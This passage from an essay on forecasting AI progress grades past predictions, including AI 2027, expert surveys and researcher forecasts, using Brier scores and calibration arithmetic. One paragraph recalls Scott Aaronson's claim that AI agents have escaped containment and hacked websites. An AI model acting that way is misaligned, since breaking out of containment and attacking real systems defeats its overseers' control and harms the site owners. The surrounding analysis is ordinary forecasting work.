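The proofs nearly eliminate the view that AI progress is slow everywhere. But they were equally likely under the other two views, so they don't help us choose between them. The overall chance of automated office work by 2035 rises from 23% to 38%, which is a substantial increase but still far below the 80% that the fastest view implies.

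Patel could accept that AI advances fastest where answers are easy to check and still expect automation soon, because he thinks AI research is one of those areas and that its benefits spread. Changing the 15% in the table to 70% to reflect his position raises the overall chance from 40% to 68%. Two people could therefore agree about what happened in mathematics and still be about 30 points apart, because they disagree about what AI research needs and what it can produce.

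Direct measurements of AI research are better evidence on that question than any theorem. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, and that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up is due to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues call the estimate very unexpected. It supports Patel's claim that AI can already do useful AI research, but doubling the pace is far short of making several years' progress in one year.

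### A median that moved less than the forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who used to work at Epoch AI, seems to have changed his mind much less. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, or around 2045. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median for full automation as 2040. His median has moved about five years earlier if the two milestones are the same, and further if "full automation" now includes physical work.

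A five-year shift is within the noise of his own estimates. In the Epoch AI podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, recorded about a year and a half after November 2023, he said an AI able to do any remote job was maybe 30 years away. The April 2025 essay gave about 20 years for what sounds like the same thing. That ten-year gap is twice the size of the shift, so a reviewer shouldn't read much into the shift.

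Another of his numbers changed much more. Erdil disagrees with people who expect superintelligence soon mainly about the software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so efficiently that progress speeds up enormously without more chips. In April 2025, he gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold in this way within a decade. In November 2026, he told Patel that the chance of such a loop was perhaps 10–20% over the next three years. If the earlier 10% was spread evenly over the decade, any three-year period had about a 3% chance, so his probability for the near future has risen roughly three- to sixfold, a large change that a median far in the future can fail to show.

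Before the Millennium proofs, he had also explained why success in mathematics would change his views only a little. On Epoch AI's podcast, he admits that he was too pessimistic about mathematics in 2023, when he thought an Olympiad gold might take about twice as long as it did. But he calls revenue a more informative surprise. In 2023 he had expected the leading AI companies to need about ten years to reach yearly revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, and by the time of the podcast 2028 or 2029 looked likely. Revenue shows that people are paying for useful work, whereas mathematicians make up a tiny part of the economy. Mathematics is also only one of perhaps hundreds of things technological progress depends on, so automating it alone would leave the other bottlenecks in place.

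This is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that look hard are easy for machines, and many that look easy are hard for them. Erdil's version starts with chess. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much computation to go from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion, counting better software as well as faster machines. Human brains don't differ nearly that much, so evolution can't have done much to optimise people for chess, and machines could overtake them fairly easily. Nearly everyone can handle objects or adapt a plan when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution has optimised those skills heavily and that they will be hard for machines to match. He grants that there are counterexamples.

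A median of 2040 is therefore good only if Erdil is right that AI's ordinary competence improves much more slowly than its mathematical ability, and that AI research will run short of computation and data even with plenty of automated researchers. In 2025 he described his arguments against the software-only singularity as "not very strong", which fits the probability he now gives it.

Matthew Barnett, his colleague on the podcast, asked Erdil why someone who keeps revising in one direction doesn't "update all the way". Erdil replied that he hadn't revised often enough to see a bias. That is a reasonable answer about his past revisions, but one of his predictions raises the same problem more sharply. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said that AI seemed very far from being able to play an arbitrary new game from Steam, an online games shop. Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder, said that an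 AI finishing an unfamiliar game like this would be a substantial reason to expect faster progress. According to Patel, Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027.

If he agrees with Besiroglu about what the game-playing AI would mean, his forecast should already include most of the change. Suppose he gives that AI an 80% chance of appearing, and would put full automation by 2035 at 50% if it appears and 25% if it doesn't. By conservation of expected evidence, he should put full automation by 2035 at 45% now. His 2040 median may already allow for this, or he may have decided that games are less informative than Besiroglu thought.

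### Holding oneself to an old condition

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacted to the same events by asking what he would have said about them in 2006. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptics like him used to dismiss the idea that AI would take over the world within their lifetimes. They said there would be warning signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, or AI solving Millennium problems, and that they would panic then. Both have now happened, so he thinks honest sceptics have to panic, as they said they would.

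This is the opposite of what Tetlock's experts did. Aaronson attacks people who respond to each AI achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted it and only the next one will count. Someone who does that can never lose an argument about AI or learn from one.

But a condition set years ago depends on beliefs that may since have proved wrong. In 2006, a sceptic might have thought that any machine able to solve a Millennium problem could also do almost everything else. We now know that a machine can solve one without having such broad abilities, so the proofs are weaker evidence of an approaching takeover than the sceptic assumed. Aaronson's response is fully right only if the proofs mean roughly what he thought they would mean twenty years ago. His other sign, AI agents breaking into real systems, bears more directly on the danger.

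A sceptic who makes this point only after the proofs deserves some suspicion, because Tetlock's experts whose forecasts had failed had the same kind of second thoughts. Erdil deserves less suspicion because he said in 2025 that automating mathematics wouldn't achieve much by itself. People who want to discount a milestone should say so before AI reaches it, and should name another that they won't discount.

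Aaronson gives neither a date nor a probability, so nobody will be able to tell later whether he reacted too strongly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* avoids this problem simply by reporting that the author's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 has risen from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The post also gives a separate, much bolder forecast for software tasks that are easy to check, so readers can see how much of the surprise the author expects to carry over to research as a whole. The author calls these guesses unstable, but a reviewer will be able to score both the old and new probabilities in 2029.

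## Using short-term results to judge a long-range forecast

People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive often disagree about next year as well. Someone who thinks AI is advancing fast enough to transform the economy by 2032 may expect it to pass a difficult test by December, while someone who thinks it is advancing too slowly to do so before 2060 may expect it to fail. A reviewer can check the test result within a year and use it to judge the two long-range forecasts. Partly for this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away.

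How much we can learn about dates from the test depends on why people expect a late arrival. They may think AI improves slowly, or that it improves quickly at tests but tests have little to do with the economy. Suppose people who expect an early arrival give AI a 60% chance of passing. Those who expect a late arrival because they think progress is slow give it 20%, and those who expect a late arrival because they distrust tests also give it 60%. The table shows what probability a reviewer who starts at 50% on early arrival should give it if AI passes.

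| Share of late forecasters who think progress is slow | Chance of a pass on the late view | Bayes factor for early arrival | Credence in early arrival after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Half | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| None | 60% | 1 | 50% |

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested an argument that did make a near-term prediction. He had found the case for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. If it was right, AI might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, meaning that it would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. METR, which measures these horizons, found no such jump. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with a historical average of about 210. Progress was still about 50% faster than usual, but the lack of a jump counted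 against the argument.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Few long-range forecasts include much detail about the next year, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the years up to superintelligence in stages, with figures for many of them.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by estimating a pace multiplier for each quantity. A multiplier of 1 means that the quantity changed as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that it changed half as fast. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, for a multiplier of roughly a third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

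The overall pace depends on how one averages these results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category before combining the categories. That gave 58–66%, which they summarised as about 65%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because they are more certain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This choice is reasonable, but it affects the date.

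To turn a pace into a date, they stretch the scenario's calendar. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication, so

new date = 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ pace.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | AI takes over all coding |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average over categories | Spring 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February 2026 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | Later headline figure | Mid-2027 |
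| 84% | Median over single predictions | Spring 2027 |

The choice of average can therefore move the date by almost a year. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this window to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% and used 75% to calculate a date. It also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 from the list. One of the removed predictions was that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Some of the estimate's increase from 65% to 75% may therefore come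 from the new list. Older predictions are less informative about the current pace, but a reviewer testing the original forecast should keep the list fixed.

A low pace can also come from a mistake about the starting point. By August the scenario's figures for how much AI speeds up AI research were well ahead of reality, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic to conclude that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI research sped up abruptly between August and November or nobody can yet measure the speed-up well. In both cases, it is risky to rescale the scenario's whole timeline by a single constant.

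The grading also covers only the period before the boldest claim in *AI 2027*, that automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year. Progress at 75% of the predicted pace up to 2026 is weak evidence about that claim. The scenario's political forecasts have done worse than its technical ones. In the scenario, the Chinese government is consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, where the technical forecasts held up and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. If governments can delay AI by years, a good record on technology isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster's dates.

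### A measure with a known finish line

A short-term measure is more useful if the forecaster can say what value it will have when the distant event happens. Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need before a company could do without its programmers, so the AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

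Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace a company's programmers at an uplift of about 20. At that rate, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and uplift would reach 20 in spring 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 would delay the date by less than four months.

The starting value matters more. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. If that was the true figure in August, the date is autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study, is 1.04, which gives spring 2030. Uplift is more closely tied to the event than benchmarks are, but it is harder to measure.

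AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but concede that they may have been subconsciously biased.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

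At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast the state of AI a year later. 421 people took part, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so most of those who didn't expect it by 2030 still expected it sooner than researchers typically do.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
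| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
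| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it.

Participants did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Only 58% of their ranges contained the revenue figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting value, which explains only part of the miss. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting value of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for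 chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to show much about skill.

Epoch AI then compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second's was 0.059. Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. The small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

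The two groups tied even though people with earlier dates tended to predict higher scores, for example on FrontierMath. Some results came in above the median forecast and others below it, so neither group gained much. The groups were also fairly alike, since about four in five people in the "late" group still expected HLMI by 2040. The survey therefore provides little evidence about forecasters who expect it in 2070.

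A more basic reason why benchmark results do little to settle the dates is that someone can expect a late arrival without expecting slow benchmark progress, as Epoch AI points out. Its example is the disagreement between Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Erdil, who has argued for dates decades away. They differ mainly in how much they think can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards HLMI. If both expect the same score on FrontierMath, the actual score can't favour either forecast, however high it is.

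### Forecasts that were mostly too low

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In his formal forecasts, made after August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average expert's forecast. AI reached 53% a year early.

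Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on mostly geopolitical questions, were further off than the AI experts. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even the scenario in *AI 2027* put the largest AI company at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Company leaders, by contrast, expected progress slightly too soon. Todd thinks someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

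Todd blames his own misses on two errors. First, he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024, because he didn't know whether the faster one would last. That was a sensible hedge at the time, but results since then have been closer to the faster trend. Second, he misread the early part of a growth curve. When a score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can soon become a high one.

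AI came close to the year-end forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel before the survey had even closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panel members forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models, up from 1.5 hours. The same survey found median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, counting only those who assumed it would come this century.

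Forecasts of AI progress have missed before. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark results. The result on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was far above what most forecasters had thought likely. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about dangers to humanity and about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the AI outcomes that later occurred.

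| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Total surprisal | 9.0 bits | 15.0 bits |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But better language models raise all four scores together, so the true ratio is much smaller. Over all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

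The tournament results also rule out one explanation for the misses, that forecasters are too cautious about technology in general. The same people were too optimistic about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 32 times the actual amount. Moving every technology forecast earlier because of the AI misses would have made these clean energy forecasts worse.

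Accuracy on the early questions also did not help identify whose long-range views to trust. The correlations between people's short-run scores and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to find the most accurate members of the expert panel and see what they believe about other topics.

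### High scores and useful work

Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which matters a great deal for transformative AI. AI revenue of $100 billion a year beat the forecasts, but it is about a thousandth of the world economy.

Measurements from inside AI companies show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he estimates that the best AI in September could do 26.7-hour software tasks with 80% success. The companies' figures for real research work imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times shorter) and 9 minutes at Google (177 times shorter). When he compares each company's figure with the benchmark estimate for its own model,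 the gaps are 33-fold and 41-fold. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

This is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do unaided in messy work, though the size of the gap is doubtful. Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible as set, no AI can succeed 80% of the time, and its horizon will look tiny no matter how capable it is. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data and may be ahead.

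AI has now managed day-long programming problems, so the claim that it never would is no longer a reason to expect slow progress. This result is much weaker evidence against the argument that progress will be slow because real work is harder to specify and check than a benchmark, and the internal figures support that argument.

### Earlier dates or wider ranges

The recent record gives some support both to moving dates earlier and to widening ranges.

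The case for moving dates earlier is that most of the surprises came sooner than forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters underestimate it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. A long list of misses can also look like stronger evidence than it is, because the misses overlap. The faster trend since 2024 caused most of the misses Todd describes, and Steinhardt's experiment and the tournament both include MATH. The record contains perhaps two or three separate surprises, which is still enough to justify raising short-term forecasts of AI's abilities.

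Even that correction can be wrong for a while. In May 2025, after a sudden jump in FrontierMath scores, Epoch AI's analysis predicted that the best score would be clearly above 50% by the end of the year. The best score at year-end was 40.7%, but nine months later it was 94%.

The case for wider ranges holds whichever way the forecasts missed. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore tell, before the outcome was known, that at least half of the respondents would be wrong, when only a tenth should be. He found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad. Overconfidence isn't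 universal, since participants in the AI Digest survey did better on benchmarks, but they were also overconfident about revenue.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low and too narrow, although she had come third in the AI Digest survey. In January she forecast the 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, Cotra (2026) guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon would end the year above 100 hours, if it could still be measured. If we fit a bell curve to the logarithm of the horizon, her January forecast gave that outcome about a 1% chance. Raising only the median would correct the pace, but the range would still be too narrow and she would be as likely to be surprised again.

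Ranges should be wider for forecasts that extend further ahead. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 14 after three.

Short-term results should move a long-range forecast only as far as the link between them justifies. Suppose a member of the expert panel expects AGI in 2050, 24 years from now, and learns that AI is improving at benchmarks twice as fast as they assumed. If they expected the skills that benchmarks measure to take all 24 years, the wait halves and the date moves to 2038. If they expected those skills to take six years, and reliability and messy work to take the other 18, the date moves only to 2047. The panel's misses on time horizons are therefore compatible with a late date, but a member who still expects AGI late should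 be able to say what will take the other 18 years and which measurements would make them lower that estimate.

It also matters whether a forecaster adds the extra width toward earlier or later dates. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project thought his model was too confident. He cut its probability that AI would replace a company's programmers by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In the same update, Lifland was glad that in 2025 he had set his median for a similar milestone at 2030, later than his model's December 2028. Both had allowed for unknown errors by moving probability to later dates. By November, they expected AI that could replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That forecast may prove wrong too, but unknown errors can also make a model's dates too late, and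 a forecaster who has mostly been surprised by how early things happened should allow for earlier dates.

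## Judging calibration when long-range outcomes are few

A run of surprises in long-range forecasts is rarely long enough to learn from, although forecasters who correct themselves after one assume that it is. Someone who makes a batch of ten-year forecasts at 30 and waits for the results before making the next batch will have learned from three batches by age 60.

Making hundreds of forecasts at once helps in judging calibration less than their number suggests, because a single cause can make many of them miss together. Charles Dillon, who studied long-range forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities, expects that the COVID-19 pandemic made many predictions from 2015 miss, across a wide range of topics.

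### How much a batch of forecasts is worth

Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of unrelated forecasts that would tell us as much as the related ones do. Suppose a batch has *n* forecasts with the same stated probability, and every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means that they all happen or all fail together. If each outcome has variance σ², the share of events that happen has variance

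σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*.

With unrelated outcomes the variance would be σ² ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

| Forecasts | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

If forecasts have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 with one another, 100 of them carry about as much information as three independent forecasts. Adding another 900 makes almost no difference, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

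Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 10% chance each, and 25 of them happen. If the events are independent, the share that happens has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so 25% is five standard deviations too high and the forecaster is almost certainly badly calibrated. If each pair of events has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 17 points, and 25% is an ordinary result.

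Nobody knows the right ρ for AI milestones, since we see only one history of AI. The formula applies only to the overall level of the forecasts. A common cause that brings every milestone forward by five years leaves their order unchanged, so a reviewer can still check whether a forecaster predicted that order correctly.

### What people have learned from old forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser, reviewing old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found other obstacles besides the missing probabilities. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available to check it disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15. Few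 forecasting exercises included a simple rival method for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the best-known exercises never went back to check their forecasts.

Forecasting websites keep better records, though most cover short periods. Dillon collected 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists, but only 1,369 of them were for more than five years ahead. Those had an average Brier score of 0.140, better than the 0.162 for predictions of less than a year. Dillon thinks people probably asked easier questions about the distant future. On Metaculus, where he had 798 resolved questions, longer forecasts scored worse, at about 0.17 compared with 0.151 for forecasts of less than a year.

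On both sites, events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap was larger for longer-range forecasts. For PredictionBook forecasts of more than five years, Dillon's fitted correction would turn a stated 50% into 32%, though he advises treating these corrections cautiously. Recent forecasts about AI have erred in the opposite direction, so a correction learned from long-range questions in general could have made them worse.

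The best evidence over a longer period comes from questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and could finish scoring only in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how well people predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would see their borders change. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. The table compares their average Brier scores with those of a rule that always forecasts the true overall frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

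| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Even 25 years out, the nuclear specialists forecast much more accurately than both the rule and the other participants. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, and nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from telling likely countries from unlikely ones. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, finds that this advantage grew with the horizon. Specialists on borders had no advantage.

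This shows that some long-range forecasting is possible, but the sample is smaller than it looks. The 42 nuclear questions covering 25 years include five positive results, which come from only India, Pakistan and North Korea because the researchers asked about the last two in both rounds. Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's that same year, so there may have been only two independent events. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

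They acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that we can observe only one course of history. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years. Had one happened, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, even though their reasoning would have been the same.

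### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

One large set of ten-year AI forecasts has now come due. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each milestone, some researchers gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. As in the later surveys, "feasible" meant that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to.

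Levermore (2023) scored the first set of answers in February 2023. He judged that 10 milestones had happened, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. If they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, the score would have been about 0.27, and 1.5 times closer, 0.29. Shuffling their answers among the milestones gave 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea of the order the milestones would come in.

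The score was rough. The researchers hadn't given probabilities for 2023, so Levermore usually rounded down to the nearest probability they had given. He also counted only what labs had made public, and he thought his count of achieved milestones was probably too low.

Later in 2023, Alexander reached a similar verdict in *Through a Glass Darkly* by comparing dates, and called the forecasts' accuracy "mind-boggling". By his grading, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% limits. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

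### The same survey ten years on

The ten years ended in the summer of 2026. We can estimate what the researchers thought would be feasible by then from Levermore's table of median answers. Fifteen milestones had a median of exactly ten years, so each had a 50% chance. For the others, we can draw straight lines between the stated points. For example, the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of translating as well as a fluent amateur within 7 years and a 90% chance within 15, so the line gives about 65% within ten. Adding up all 32 probabilities gives 18 or 19 expected successes.

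Grading the milestones takes a lot of judgement. The strict count below includes only tasks that AI has clearly done or that follow from something it has clearly done. The generous count uses the survey's literal definition and adds tasks that a leading lab could plausibly do within a year.

| Milestones | Strict | Generous | Judgement call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten that Levermore counted | 10 | 10 | Accepts his grades, although Alexander counts two of the ten (transcribing speech and showing a scene from a new angle) in one table and not in another |
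| High-school history essay | 1 | 1 | Alexander counted it in 2023 and Levermore did not |
| Fluent translation, recognising an object from one labelled image, reading aloud | 3 | 3 | Compares AI with an ordinary person, not the best one |
| Matching top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 1 | 1 | Inferred from the Olympiad gold and the Millennium proofs |
| Proving theorems fit for top journals | 1 | 1 | Counts the Millennium proofs, although people chose the problems |
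| Phone banking, two kinds of song, two kinds of unfamiliar language, finding the physical laws of a virtual world | 0 | 6 | Plausible for a leading lab, but hard to confirm on the exact terms |
| Six game-playing tasks | 0 | 6 | Labs have little reason to try the exact terms, such as mastering Go from only 50,000 games |
| Beating the best humans in a 5-kilometre race | 0 | 1 | Assumes that a lab could build a fast enough robot within a year |
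| Folding laundry, assembling any Lego set | 0 | 0 | Assumes that robots still lack the dexterity |
| Writing a *New York Times* bestseller | 0 | 0 | Sales depend on more than the writing |
| Total | 16 | 29 | |

Here are the same grades, sorted by the probability the researchers had given.

| Chance by 2026 | Milestones | Expected to happen | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
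| 50% | 15 | 7.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 55–65% | 4 | 2.4 | 3 | 4 |
| 90% or more | 9 | 8.2 | 4 | 8 |

On the strict count, the total is close to what the researchers expected, but they were much too sure at both ends of the scale. Fewer than half of the milestones they thought nearly certain happened, mostly because AI didn't master the games. Two of the four they thought very unlikely also happened, both in mathematics. On the generous count, they erred mainly by dating nearly everything too late. The same answers can therefore support either of the usual corrections, widening the ranges or moving the dates earlier, depending on how one reads "feasible".

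The Brier score is 0.32 on the strict count and 0.24 on the generous one, if we treat probabilities above 90% as 95% and the Putnam forecast as 5%. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The 15 milestones at 50% each score 0.25 whether they happened or not, so grading affects the result only through the other 17. Levermore's 0.21 isn't strictly comparable, because he rounded where we interpolated, but the survey looks less impressive than it did in 2023.

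The generous count is weaker evidence that the researchers' forecasts were too slow than it looks, because the milestones were closely related. Alexander reports that ChatGPT alone met five of them. If the milestones were unrelated, 29 successes would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number. With a correlation of 0.3, the 32 milestones are worth about three unrelated ones, and the excess is only about 1.4 standard deviations.

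It is also somewhat unclear what the researchers believed. Those asked to name a year for even odds of a top-forty song gave a median of ten years, but those asked for its probability within ten years gave 27.5%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) combined all the answers and reported that researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. Levermore's table uses only the years that people named, and puts 28 within ten years. Each median also comes from few people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists 13 answers for Lego, 14 for laundry and 26 for translation.

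### When the starting year decides the result

Grace repeated the survey with the same questions in the summer of 2022, and the new group did far worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that had happened by the time he wrote. All nine came earlier than the new median forecasts, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. They expected the five milestones that ChatGPT met to be between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT came out three months later.

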